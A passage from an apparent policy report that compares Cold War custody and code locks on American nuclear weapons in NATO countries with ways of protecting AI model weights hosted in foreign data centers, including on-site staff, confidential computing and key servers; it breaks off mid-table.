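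The State Department grew worried and sent a man to inspect some of the sites in the summer of 1960, but he got no further than Paris because Norstad objected. The Defense Department finally supplied its detailed custody agreements with allied forces on 30 January 1961, after the congressmen had made their own tour. A State Department memorandum of 28 February concluded that once warheads were mounted on aircraft and missiles, it was virtually impossible to judge a custody arrangement without seeing it. The memorandum also predicted that the military would keep pressing for small changes to improve readiness, each of which might weaken custody a little more.

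The Defense Department held that custody overseas should be left to its own commanders. That may be sensible most of the time, since commanders know their bases, but in this case it meant that only the people who had loosened the system were entitled to check it.

### The military's reply

The Defense Department based its case on readiness. It had told the committee that nobody could get a weapon without permission except by force, and that an American custodian would remove an essential part of each weapon and keep it separately unless doing so would seriously interfere with readiness. That exception almost by definition covered aircraft that had five minutes to take off.

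Marvin Stern, a Pentagon research official, proposed mechanical or electronic locks in March 1961. About two months later, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, replied that the stockpile programme was sound and needed no changes. The State Department's *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961), a memorandum by the department lawyer John Pender, sets out their argument and criticises it. The Chiefs held that readiness ruled out absolute security, so commanders had to balance military needs against such things as trust among allies, discipline and American law. They also thought that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. They noted that custodial units could destroy weapons about to fall into enemy hands, but did not say the same about weapons that an ally tried to seize.

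Pender thought that the argument about devices assumed what it needed to prove, since a lock might be worth having even if it reduced readiness somewhat. He was most disturbed by the impression that units in the field would use their weapons when they believed they were under attack, without waiting for the president.

The Chiefs had a point about readiness, since bombs that took hours to load might never have left the ground in a surprise Soviet attack. But that was a reason to accept weak custody, and the Defense Department had told Congress that custody was strong. Holifield objected less to the balance the military had chosen than to the fact that it had chosen in secret and kept describing custody in the same terms as before.

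President Kennedy asked for another review in August 1961, during the Berlin crisis. According to OpEdNews' *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, which reprints an account by the National Security Archive, a task force under General Earle Partridge found that safeguards for weapons under American control were adequate but recommended further steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Kennedy that the task force had not concentrated on the security of the weapons and that the Defense Department should study it further.

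### What changed after the inquiry

Kennedy's halt on new deployments for allied forces lasted until the spring of 1962, when he approved about 1,000 more warheads. These would bring the total for those forces to roughly 1,580 by July. The *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) lists the conditions. No American or allied alert aircraft would carry two-stage hydrogen weapons. Turkish strike aircraft would get no nuclear weapons for the time being. Permissive action links would have top priority, but the warheads would go to Europe before the links were ready.

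Officials admitted that they were partly trapped by earlier sales, because the United States had sold allies aircraft and missiles designed for nuclear warheads and felt bound to supply the warheads. Someone at the briefing asked whether the government would publish its custody arrangements for alert aircraft, and was told that it had done so in general terms and that saying more would be undesirable until the new locks had made custody more effective. The administration evidently did not think that guards were enough.

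At a closed hearing in September 1962, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1962) heard that a recent inspection had found much better security for the weapons assigned to NATO forces. The services were choosing and training custodians more carefully, and checking their backgrounds and emotional stability. Holifield nevertheless told General Lyman Lemnitzer, who was about to take over Norstad's command, that in some cases the United States had in effect given up possession of the weapons on alert aircraft. Senator Wallace Bennett warned that local pressures could gradually weaken the arrangements until they existed only on paper.

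Quick Reaction Alert continued. A November 1965 press report, *N.A.T.O. Allies Have Nuclear Warheads*, found American weapons still mounted on German F-104 aircraft. The reforms had therefore kept the practice that caused the alarm, but added better personnel and, in time, locks. Custodians could return to guarding bombs in storage only when the alerts ended and the vaults allowed aircraft to be loaded quickly.

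Today's squadrons face regular inspections. The unit at Büchel passed a NATO evaluation of its strike mission and then had to prepare for an American inspection of nuclear safety and security. Until 1998, according to NRDC's *US Nuclear Weapons in Europe*, NATO had no procedure for monitoring whether American nuclear units were ready for their mission. Its military headquarters then asked the US Air Force for summaries of the Air Force's own evaluations. A thirteen-year NATO programme also spent $384 million on security, communications and facilities at storage sites in five countries, and Kristensen and colleagues describe new alarm systems, cables and fences at several bases.

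### Putting the supplier's staff in a foreign data center

The nearest AI equivalent to Kleine Brogel would be a data center that a local company owns and guards, with an American supplier's servers in a locked cage inside. The supplier would have its own staff in the building day and night, and only they could open the cage, working in pairs. The two-person rule would also apply to commands, so a server would not carry out an administrator's command to export the weights or change its software until a second person approved it.

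The staff's duties would be much like those of a Munitions Support Squadron. They would check arriving servers against a list, look for broken seals, and install the machines themselves. They would watch any local technician repairing the power or cooling. They would account for failed storage drives and destroy them, because a discarded drive may still hold a readable copy of the weights. They could also look for unauthorised devices, and disconnect or switch off the servers in an emergency.

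Having the supplier's staff guard the servers is worth doing because it limits the physical access that worried the Carnegie Endowment about a "semifriendly" host. To tamper with a caged server, the host would have to deceive the staff, bribe them or force its way past them, and in the last case the supplier would at least know that something had happened.

How far such staff would help depends on who is attacking:

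| Danger | What staff on site could do | What would get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue individual | Prevent anyone from working on a server alone | Two insiders acting together, or an administrator working from elsewhere |
| Host's staff | Keep local technicians out of the cage or watch them work | Forbidden use of the model through an ordinary account |
| Host government | Raise the alarm and switch the servers off | Police or soldiers who arrive faster than the staff can act |
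| Third state | Notice an intruder or unfamiliar equipment | A break-in over the network, or hardware altered before delivery |

The last row is the most serious. A guard at Volkel can see whether a vault is open and hear an aircraft leave. Staff in the cage could not tell by looking whether a server was answering customers' questions or sending its weights to an intruder on another continent. They would also struggle to detect a chip or circuit board altered in the factory or in transit, because it would have the right serial number and might well pass every test they could run. Only software could detect such attacks, if anything can, and people in another country can monitor its alarms.

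Requiring a second person is also less reliable for software than for bombs. Both members of a weapons crew can see the bomb and know what an improper act looks like. An engineer approving a colleague's command may see only a few lines of code, and may be tired and have dozens more requests to review. If approval becomes a habit, one person can in effect act alone. Suppliers could reduce this risk by making dangerous commands rare and by having the second approver work on a different team, preferably in the United States, where the host has no power over them.

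Hosted weights must stay usable all day, so they are more like the nuclear-armed aircraft kept on alert in 1960 than the bombs stored in vaults. Staff could keep spare copies offline and under two locks, much like bombs in a vault, but the copy in use is the most worth attacking.

The commercial pressure would resemble the military pressure for readiness. Norstad wanted aircraft that could take off within five minutes. A cloud company wants its service to stay up, and when it fails at night, the quickest repair is often to let one experienced engineer do whatever is necessary. A supplier may allow this once in an emergency and later find that half the team has standing permission to do the same. Each exception would be reasonable by itself, as the State Department's lawyers expected the military's refinements to be.

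The lone serviceman inside the fence could watch but probably could not stop anything. A data center engineer whose only instruction is to telephone headquarters would be in the same position as the officer in the ready room. To be useful in a crisis, the staff would need standing authority to cut off the servers and a switch that worked without the host's network or permission. Even then, they would be civilians under local law, with far less protection than American troops have.

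Pender's memorandum distinguishes custody, which means physically guarding a weapon so that nobody gets access to it, from control, which means preventing its unauthorised use. He thought that a lock would solve the problem of control but not of custody, because someone could still seize a locked weapon. The distinction applies well to model weights, though the position is almost reversed. On their own, staff and cages give a supplier the kind of custody that satisfied the Joint Chiefs in 1961, but they do little to control how the model is used or to stop copies leaving over the network.

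A supplier would need far fewer guards per server than a squadron has per bomb, which is about ten. A large data center may have many thousands of servers, but the supplier could put one cage around many of them and guard the doors. The cost per server would be highest at small sites, where a crew large enough to cover every shift in pairs might guard only a few racks. That is a reason to keep the most capable models in a few large foreign sites instead of many small ones.

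A supplier would also need an outsider to check the arrangement. In 1960 the Joint Chiefs thought custody was sound, and the State Department did not know of the problems. They came to light because congressmen visited the bases with a weapons scientist who could recognize them. A company's assurance that its server cages abroad are secure is about as reliable as the Defense Department's assurance was then. An American agency could send its own inspectors, including engineers able to test the machines, but it has no automatic right to enter a building in Abu Dhabi. The United States would have to obtain that right from the host government and the data center's owner before the first server arrived, while it could still refuse to send the weights.

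## Permissive action links, the code locks on the weapons

Permissive action links (PALs) lock the weapon itself, so a pilot who gets past the guards and flies away with the bomb still can't arm it. President Kennedy ordered these locks in June 1962 for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO. Engineers have since replaced simple dial locks with coded electronics that can ruin the weapon if someone tampers with it.

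How much control a PAL gives depends on how hard it is to bypass and who has the code. The designs are still secret, but declassified papers reveal a good deal about both.

### Where the locks came from

Nobody seems certain who first proposed a coded lock. According to Citizendium's *Permissive Action Link*, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy claimed credit for the idea, but there is evidence that Fred Iklé of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had it in 1957 or 1958 and did not push it. The American weapons laboratories at Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia also studied the problem.

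Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, divides this work into safety, security and use control. Broadly, safety prevents accidents, security keeps intruders away, and use control stops people who have already reached the weapon from setting it off. PALs belong to use control. An allied ground crew is supposed to be near the bomb, so a fence can't protect the bomb from the crew.

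Harold Agnew, the Los Alamos scientist who had toured the bases with the congressmen, described a prototype in a memo of January 1961. A small decoder would sit in a hard-to-reach part of the weapon, connected by a cable to a socket near an access door, where the crew would send in the code. The decoder would hold a switch open in the weapon's arming circuits until it received the right signal.

That switch was well placed. A bomb of this kind fires many detonators at the same instant, 92 in one early design, using current from a unit that must charge first. A lock between that unit and the detonators would need a switch for each detonator. Breaking the circuit before the unit takes only one switch and also prevents the unit from charging without the code.

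Permissive action links were originally called "prohibited", "proscribed" or "prescribed" action links, depending on the account. Officials changed the word to "permissive", apparently because officers would find it easier to accept.

Bellovin (2004) lists enemy countries, terrorists, rogue American troops and allies among those the locks are meant to stop, and says allies were the original reason for them. *When your security is too secure* (Bellovin, 2025) adds that officials feared Soviet-bloc forces would overrun a base before anyone could use or remove its weapons. Many senior generals, however, thought Kennedy too young and too liberal, and took his order to install the locks as a sign that he distrusted the American military.

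### Wiesner's four objectives

Kennedy asked his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, how quickly and at what cost the government could fit locks to its nuclear weapons overseas. Wiesner replied on 29 May 1962, after consulting the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department. His memorandum is attached to the order that followed, the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962).

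Wiesner thought the answer depended on what the locks were for. He listed four possible objectives, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stopping a disturbed individual from using a weapon.
2. Meeting the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Preventing American or allied forces from using weapons without authority during high tension or combat.
4. Making sure that nobody could use a weapon after an organised group or a foreign power had seized it by force.

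He did not explain the ranking, but a likely reason is that each attacker has more time and skill than the last. A disturbed guard might have a few minutes and whatever tools he could carry. A military unit has technicians who know the weapon, and a government that has captured a weapon can give it to its best engineers for as long as they need.

Existing safeguards already dealt with the disturbed individual, at least in part, but seizure was a harder problem. Wiesner found that the locks could not fully achieve the fourth objective until they were developed further, so that a weapon would destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock. If a lock only breaks a circuit, a captor with plenty of time can open the weapon, trace the wires and reconnect them. The attempt to bypass the lock must therefore destroy something he can't replace.

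The second objective is odd to rank by difficulty because it is partly a legal question. Wiesner said it was beyond the scope of his review. Although a lock does not settle the old dispute over who possesses a bomb mounted on an allied aircraft, it makes the answer matter less, because an ally that possesses a locked bomb still can't use it.

Wiesner started with the best equipment available and asked what it would do, rather than designing a programme to meet any one of the objectives. Bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened on a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take this lock, so a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for their arming plug. Troops would keep the plugs for these bombs, for 8-inch artillery shells and for short-range missiles such as the Honest John in safes that could destroy their contents.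 He had no specific proposal for the Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon that was particularly difficult to secure because it was so small and likely to be so far forward.

Wiesner expected the locks to give further and "probably decisive" protection against disturbed individuals. He made a weaker claim about military forces, writing that the locks would "deter" them from unauthorised use. He did not claim that the locks would stop a government that had taken the weapons. He left that problem for later research, and a supplier worried about a host or a rival state taking its model weights would have to begin with it.

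### The five options and the order

Three policy choices determined the size of the programme. The president could lock every weapon or only the most dangerous ones, include or leave out weapons for American forces, and include or leave out those based in Britain. The Atomic Energy Commission estimated the time and cost of five combinations:

| Option | Weapons covered | Expected completion | Total cost |
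|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Jupiter missile warheads in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert, four per squadron | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| 2 | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| 3 | All weapons for allied forces, including those in Britain | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| 4 | As option 3, plus American forces' NATO weapons outside Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
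| 5 | As option 4, plus American weapons in Britain and on aircraft carriers in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Wiesner concluded that even the largest programme was feasible at relatively small cost, so the president could decide on policy grounds alone. On 6 June Kennedy chose option 5. His order covered weapons already held by NATO commands and any sent later, for both American and allied forces. He also told the Atomic Energy Commission to study more advanced locks urgently.

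More than half of the money went to weapons for American forces. Kennedy did not state his reasons in the order, but locking only the allies' weapons would have made it plain that Washington distrusted them. He instructed the defense secretary to consult the State Department about the political problems of having some weapons assigned to American forces and others to allies. Locking every weapon also made practical sense, because an army that overran a base could seize weapons meant for either American or allied forces.

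### How long the installation took

This programme cannot have been completed by September 1962, three months after the order, as some accounts claim. Wiesner expected option 5 to take until August 1964 even as a crash programme.

Other documents support the later date. At the *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* in May 1962, Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said that work on the Jupiter missiles could start late that summer and might not finish until the autumn of 1963. Bombs and other missiles would follow. In March 1963 the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority for resources, which would have made little sense if it had finished six months earlier. The Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) came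 with an installation schedule listing requirements for 1964, 1965 and 1966.

The mistake may have arisen because some locks were in place by the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey were due to get them first but did not have them yet. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's explicit permission.

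Installation continued after 1966. In 1974 two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey, fought each other, and Defense Secretary James Schlesinger learned that many of the shorter-range American weapons had no PALs and that some commanders in the two countries wanted to get hold of the weapons. Fitting PALs to the rest took another two years. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical combination locks, which Wiesner had recommended only as a stopgap for certain bombs.

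The United States sent the weapons first and added the locks afterwards. Each delay therefore left weapons without locks on bases already in use, and the government had little leverage over its own services, which could keep the weapons in the field in the meantime. If the government had required working locks before any warhead left the country, the people who wanted the deployment would have been under pressure to get the locks working.

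### From dial locks to twelve-digit codes

Later PALs fall into lettered categories. Accounts differ on some details, such as whether the earliest electromechanical type took four digits or five, but the general development is clear:

| Type | Code length | Typical use | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combination lock | 3 to 5 digits | Artillery shells, demolition charges, short-range missiles | Later versions let two people each know half of the code |
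| Category A | 4 digits | Missiles such as the Pershing | A coded switch in the weapon, which the crew opened with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | Bombs | Control from the cockpit, relocking and code changes; a limit on wrong tries in later models |
| Category C | 6 digits | Unclear; possibly a late version of category B | A longer code, with limited tries |
| Category D | 6 digits | Lance missiles, later bombs and shells | Several working codes, plus codes for training and for disabling the weapon |
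| Category F | 12 digits | Newer weapons | Partly electronic; repeated wrong codes disable the weapon |

A short code with a limit on tries protects a stolen weapon better than a somewhat longer code without one. A thief who could test one code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours, all six-digit codes in about 116 days, and all twelve-digit codes in more than 300,000 years. If the lock allowed only ten tries, his chance of guessing a six-digit code would be 1 in 100,000, however long he had. The real limit is not public.

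When the last allowed try fails, the simplest response is lockout, in which the PAL stops accepting codes. Category F goes further and disables the weapon, which then has to go back to the factory in the United States for rebuilding. The risk is that a frightened crew could mistype the code several times and disable a weapon it had been properly ordered to use.

One version of the Category D link accepted any of six codes, so a headquarters could unlock a whole group of weapons with one transmission and leave others locked. A training code let crews rehearse the procedure and get a realistic response without unlocking anything. Six valid codes make a lucky guess six times as likely, but it is still very unlikely when tries are limited.

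American troops can also disable a weapon on purpose. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a safety manual, calls this command disablement and distinguishes it from active protection, in which sensors in the weapon may detect tampering and disable critical parts automatically. Command disablement requires someone loyal to the United States who is still able to act, while active protection can work after the guards have gone, as Wiesner's fourth objective required.

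### Why the lock is deep inside the weapon

A thief can defeat a lock by finding the code or by bypassing the lock. Long codes and limits on the number of attempts do not prevent a bypass. Designers simply attached the first PALs to the weapon's wiring, and soon recognised that a competent technician could bypass them by connecting the wires on either side.

One weapons designer said that bypassing a permissive action link should be about as complex as removing a patient's tonsils from the wrong end. Designers buried the lock's switch deep inside the weapon, so that nobody could reach it without taking much of the weapon apart and putting it back together correctly. They also disguised the switch's shape and markings, so that its purpose was hard to guess without the manual.

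Depth and disguise only delay a thief, though, and from 1961 scientists at Livermore worked on making the weapon useless to anyone who tampered with the lock. By 1964 they had shown that this could work. Later weapons have a protective skin around the PAL or the entire device, and penetrating it causes damage that a thief can't repair on the spot. According to one unconfirmed report, a more violent method uses a small explosive charge to distort the plutonium core. The core would then not explode properly until someone had machined it back into shape, which is difficult and dangerous.

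In a 1987 study of the locks, Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported a belief among specialists that the latest types would defeat even a captor with a full set of drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. The Department of Defense manual makes a weaker claim, that coded devices "delay" deliberate unauthorised acts. The two differ partly because Stein and Feaver were describing the best locks, while the manual covers all of them. No outsider can check the stronger claim. Even if it is true, a captor who couldn't set off the bomb as it stands would still have the nuclear material and a good example of American design.

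It is also unclear whether the code does more than close a switch. Engineers outside the programme have suggested that a modern weapon might store its firing instructions encrypted, with the PAL code as the key. A thief who bypassed the lock would then still lack information the weapon needs to work. Donald Cotter, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1987 that the newer circuits used cryptographic techniques, but no public evidence confirms that they encrypt the firing instructions. The known designs seem to rely on blocked circuits and a tamper-proof barrier.

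### Who holds the code

Wiesner wrote that a PAL's code could be "held at any echelon of command", down to the American custodial officer on the base. He said this partly to reassure the military. If the locks proved too restrictive, the government could give the code to the officer in the field, and the weapons would be as ready as before.

If an officer at the base knows the code, the weapons are nearly as exposed as they would be without locks. He can use the code without authorization, and the host's soldiers can threaten him until he gives it up. The lock would still stop a lone guard or pilot who didn't know the code. Protecting against the host requires keeping the code out of its reach, preferably in another country. Ukraine was the host in such an arrangement in the early 1990s, when it had Soviet weapons on its soil but not the codes.

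The code that unlocks a weapon is separate from the order to use it. The president carries codes that prove his identity to the people who pass on his orders, but these do not unlock weapons. The PAL codes circulate fairly widely among headquarters, but not among the commanders of individual weapons. At least some air bases store them, apparently in encrypted form, and must destroy them early in an emergency.

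Cotter described the difficulty of choosing how many places should hold the codes. Having too many weakens control, because a code can leak from any of them. Having too few lets an enemy make the weapons unusable by destroying a handful of headquarters. In his account, the solution was to let commanders pass codes outward in a crisis and take back control as the crisis died down.

A person who knows a code can't be made to forget it, so taking back control means changing the codes. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an online reference work, the codes usually change on a regular schedule, and arming a weapon takes two different codes entered at about the same time, so no single person needs to know enough to arm one. The officials who manage the codes worked under a similar rule from early on. *Briefing to the Gilpatric Committee by William J. Howard* (1964) described a process that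 used two teams.

Changing the codes is laborious when it involves visiting every weapon on several bases. In 1995 the United States began building a computerised code management system, with nine software and five hardware products. The system became fully operational in November 2001 and covered every PAL by the spring of 2004. It lets crews recode and lock weapons much faster, which makes it practical to replace codes whenever someone might have compromised them.

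### Always and never

When Sandia National Laboratories released a documentary on nuclear weapons safety, it said the weapons should always work if called upon, but never detonate through accident, equipment failure, human mistake or malicious intent. Engineers call this the always/never problem. The two demands conflict because almost anything that makes unauthorised use harder adds a step that could fail during authorised use.

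Wiesner's memorandum contains the best reply to the Joint Chiefs' argument that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. He thought the lock was too simple to make the weapon less reliable. The code might still fail to arrive, but he pointed out that a commander could send it wherever he could send an order to fire. Suppose an order has a 90 per cent chance of getting through a damaged network. Sending the code in a separate message with the same odds would lower the chance that both arrive to 81 per cent, but sending it inside the order would keep the chance at 90 per cent.

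On this reasoning, a well-run lock significantly restricts only a unit that might fire without orders. That may explain some of the military's resistance to the locks, if the State Department was right to suspect that units in the field would not wait for the president.

The Chiefs were right that orders and codes might both fail to arrive. A president can guard against this by authorising commanders in advance to fire if they lose contact with Washington, as Eisenhower did in 1959. But those commanders also need the codes in advance, and then the lock no longer stops them from firing too early. However the lock is engineered, the president has to choose between the risk that commanders cannot fire when they should and the risk that they fire too early.

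The locks helped readiness in one way the Chiefs had overlooked. A commander with unlocked weapons has to keep them together under guard, where one attack could destroy or capture them all. Locked weapons are safer to spread out in a crisis, so more of them should survive. The freedom to spread them out eventually persuaded the military to accept PALs.

Even so, the two demands have not had equal weight. Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, quotes the former missile officer Bruce Blair, who thought that control of the most destructive American weapons had leaned "much more strongly toward always". Burr also recounts how two Sandia scientists argued for safer designs in the early 1970s by showing officials circuit boards burned in nuclear accidents. Many in the military were hostile and thought the weapons were already safe enough,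 and the briefing took years to affect those in service.

One reason for the imbalance may be that readiness is easier to measure. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) discusses a 2020 instruction from the US strategic command. It treats the probability that crews will receive a valid order and carry out every step as a testable quantity. Commanders can track that probability through rehearsals, but they can't do the same for unauthorised use, which has never happened.

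PALs also protect best before a war begins, because they can't prevent unauthorised use of a weapon once headquarters has sent out its code. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes them as a barrier to use before the president authorises it, meant to keep weapons safe in transit and storage. It argues that no command system can combine the flexibility that war requires with tight control, and that the danger of an unauthorised launch grows after a first limited strike.

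### The eight zeros

The story that the secret launch code was 00000000 is about Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States, not the bombs in Europe. Many people know about nuclear code locks only from this story.

The claim that the Strategic Air Command quietly set the locks to all zeros comes from a 2004 essay by Blair, who served as a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s. The blog post *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013) reprints the essay. The command, which ran the Air Force's bombers and long-range missiles, worried more about the locks interfering with a wartime order than about an unauthorised launch. Under the checklist, crews had to confirm that nobody had dialled in any other digit. Blair recalled that Robert McNamara, defense secretary when the missiles entered service, was outraged when Blair told him decades later.

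In January 2014, the Air Force denied to the House Armed Services Committee that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own manuals. The 1973 edition put the code switches at 00000000 "under normal conditions". According to Blair, the launch checklist had no step for entering a code, which suggests that the zeros were not just a resting position to be replaced before launch. The crew turned one switch, and the panel sent whatever code was already set. He also quoted the command's official history for 1977, which describes a plan to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them.

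That history is strong evidence for Blair's main point, because no one would have needed to remove the code if crews had not had it. The Air Force's sentence may be literally true, in that no crew ever enabled a missile for a wartime launch, but it does not rebut the charge that crews could have done so without receiving a code.

Blair also went too far in presenting the zeros as a breach of the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive, Memorandum 160, which covered weapons for NATO commands. The Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off any decision on those missiles until a feasibility study was ready. The Minuteman locks also had a different purpose. They were there to restrain American launch officers, who otherwise faced only a rule that two of them had to turn separate keys within seconds of each other. Bellovin has read that officers worked out how one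 person could turn both keys with a spoon and a piece of string.

In 1977, new panels began requiring crews to dial in a code that would reach them only with the launch order. Bellovin attributes the change to Blair's complaints to Congress, but Blair himself said the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by using fewer crews, which meant more frequent shifts and letting one officer sleep on duty. With only one officer awake, the two-person rule no longer protected the missiles, so the command needed a lock whose code was kept elsewhere.

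## Encryption as a code lock for model weights

The closest equivalent of a permissive action link (PAL) for model weights is encryption, which scrambles a file so that nobody can read it without a key. A supplier can send its model abroad encrypted, keep the key at home, and release the key only to a machine that passes a check. Someone who copies the encrypted file without the key can't use the model, much as someone who steals a bomb locked by a PAL can't detonate it without the code.

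In May 2026, Google was offering a frontier model in preview on customers' own servers, under this kind of lock. The lock protects well against curious administrators and most intruders, but much less against a host that can physically open the machines, because the model has to stay unlocked while it runs.

### How the supplier locks and unlocks a model

Encrypting a stored file is routine, but when someone runs the model, its weights are normally readable in the machine's memory. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the AI developer's guide for its customers, the company that provides the machines can then read anything in that memory.

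A trusted execution environment (TEE) closes most of this gap. It is a protected area of a processor, meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. The processor encrypts the area's memory and disables the tools engineers normally use to inspect a running program. The industry calls this confidential computing.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by a security company and the developer of the Claude models, gives a detailed design for running a model in a TEE. The supplier typically encrypts the weights with one key and then encrypts that key with another, which it keeps on a key server. The encrypted weights can sit in ordinary cloud storage. Starting the model then takes six steps:

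1. The host's staff start a loader program inside the TEE. The loader contains no secrets, so both sides can read its code.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs a report that includes it. This is attestation.
3. The loader sends the report to the key server, along with a public key that it has just generated. Anyone can encrypt a message with a public key, but only the loader can decrypt the result.
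4. The key server checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint matches software the supplier has approved.
5. If both checks succeed, the server encrypts the key to the weights with the loader's public key and sends it back. The message passes through the host's machines, but the host can't read it.
6. The loader decrypts the weights inside the TEE and begins to answer requests.

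AI models run mainly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protected area has to include the GPUs. Those made by NVIDIA, the leading maker of GPUs for AI, verify their own firmware before the operating system can communicate with them, as the software company Red Hat (2026) explains. The hardware also encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU, and between GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026).

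This lock has one advantage over a PAL, which opens for whoever enters the code. The key server also checks which program will use the key, so a host can't unlock the weights in a program that leaves out the supplier's safeguards.

But if the supplier forgets to withdraw approval from an old loader with a known flaw, an attacker can start that version and receive the key. Someone must also confirm that the approved program matches the code both sides have read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that each party separately build the program from the same code and compare the results.

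A model trained outside a TEE also exists in readable form on the supplier's own systems, and that copy may be easier to steal than the encrypted one abroad. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the readable copy once the encrypted one exists or training inside a TEE from the start. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a similar measure called model locking, in which AI chips encrypt the weights during training and only authorised chips can decrypt them. It presents this as a way to delay or control deployment, not as a full safeguard.

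### Where the key stays and how permission expires

As with a PAL's code, how well encryption protects the weights depends largely on who holds the key, so the supplier has to decide where to put its key server.

The most convenient option is to use the key service of the cloud company that hosts the model. But that company could then use the key to decrypt the weights, and an attacker who took over the supplier's administrator account could change the rules to give himself access. The supplier can avoid both risks by running its own key server, but it must then build the server securely and reach the data center over an outside network. A third option is to generate the key inside the TEE and keep it there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic interpret a RAND report on securing weights as effectively requiring this for the models that most need protection.

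Keeping the key inside the TEE protects it best from theft, but it makes the arrangement less like a PAL. If the key is already in a machine in Abu Dhabi, the supplier can't lock the model by withholding the key. For a supplier worried mainly about the host, a key server in the United States is probably the better choice. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend logging every use of the key. For particularly risky models, they suggest keeping the key server offline and connecting it only when a model has to start.

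If the supplier disables a model's key, the model will fail to decrypt when it starts up, according to NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests*. A copy that is already running, however, has its weights decrypted in memory and does not need the key again. The supplier could order it to stop, but the host controls the network and could block the order.

Two proposals for controlling AI chips avoid this problem by making permission expire unless someone renews it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would spread thousands of small circuits through a chip, each of which would stop an essential function unless it had recently received authorisation. The paper proposes this because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025)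 describes licences that unlock a set amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows. Because these licences limit computation rather than time, the host can't extend one by tampering with a clock.

A supplier could write a similar rule into the loader, making it erase the weights unless the key server keeps renewing its permission. Suppose permission lasts 24 hours and the loader renews it every hour. If the supplier decides to cut the host off, the model may run for up to another 24 hours. If the key server breaks down, the service keeps running for at least 23 hours. Shortening the period makes the cut-off faster but leaves less time to repair the key server before customers lose service.

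### What companies had deployed by late 2026

Confidential computing works on NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips, and Red Hat expects it to work on the next generation, Rubin. In April 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues noted in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that confidential computing did not yet cover work spread over several GPUs, which large models need. By June 2026, Asad and Grunseid had run a model with 229 billion parameters on eight linked Blackwell GPUs with the encryption switched on.

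NVIDIA now publishes a standard design for developers who want to put closed models on machines their customers control. On its developer site, NVIDIA says the biggest risk for companies that supply models is that the owner of the infrastructure will steal the weights. It has also made a general release of software for running such models in containers, a standard way of packaging programs in data centers, and its *Release Notes* list support for NVIDIA's H100 and H200 chips.

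A few well-known developers have agreed to use the technology. At a Dell conference in May 2026, NVIDIA announced that Google's Gemini 3.0 was available in preview on Dell servers with Blackwell chips, and that SpaceXAI would bring its latest models to customers' premises in the same way. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* also lists Deepgram, which protects its voice models on customers' sites, and Apple, which is to use NVIDIA's technology to expand its private cloud service.

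Cohere uses TEEs, in its Model Vault Encrypted, mainly to keep customers' prompts and answers secret from everyone, including Cohere. Intel checks the attestation reports, according to Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, so customers need not take Cohere's word that the protection is on. The same hardware can therefore protect a customer's data from the supplier as well as the supplier's weights from a host.

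Most of these customers are businesses that could expect a lawsuit if they broke into the machines. A foreign state, or a company close to one, has less to fear. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* describes a very large data center under construction in Abu Dhabi, where the Emirati company G42 will probably own the chips and OpenAI will use them. A machine's owner usually has ordinary reasons to open it, such as repairs, and these locks are weakest against that kind of access.

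### The lock against Wiesner's four objectives

Wiesner's four objectives for PALs, and his ranking of them by difficulty, hold up well for hosted weights:

| Wiesner's objective | Equivalent for hosted weights | How well the lock works | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a disturbed individual | A technician or administrator at the data center acts alone | Well, since he sees only encrypted data | An insider at the supplier who can change the key server's rules |
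| Meet the legal and political requirements of control | The supplier has to show that it still decides where the model runs | Fairly well, since the key server can log every release | Doubt over whether a host that runs locked weights possesses them |
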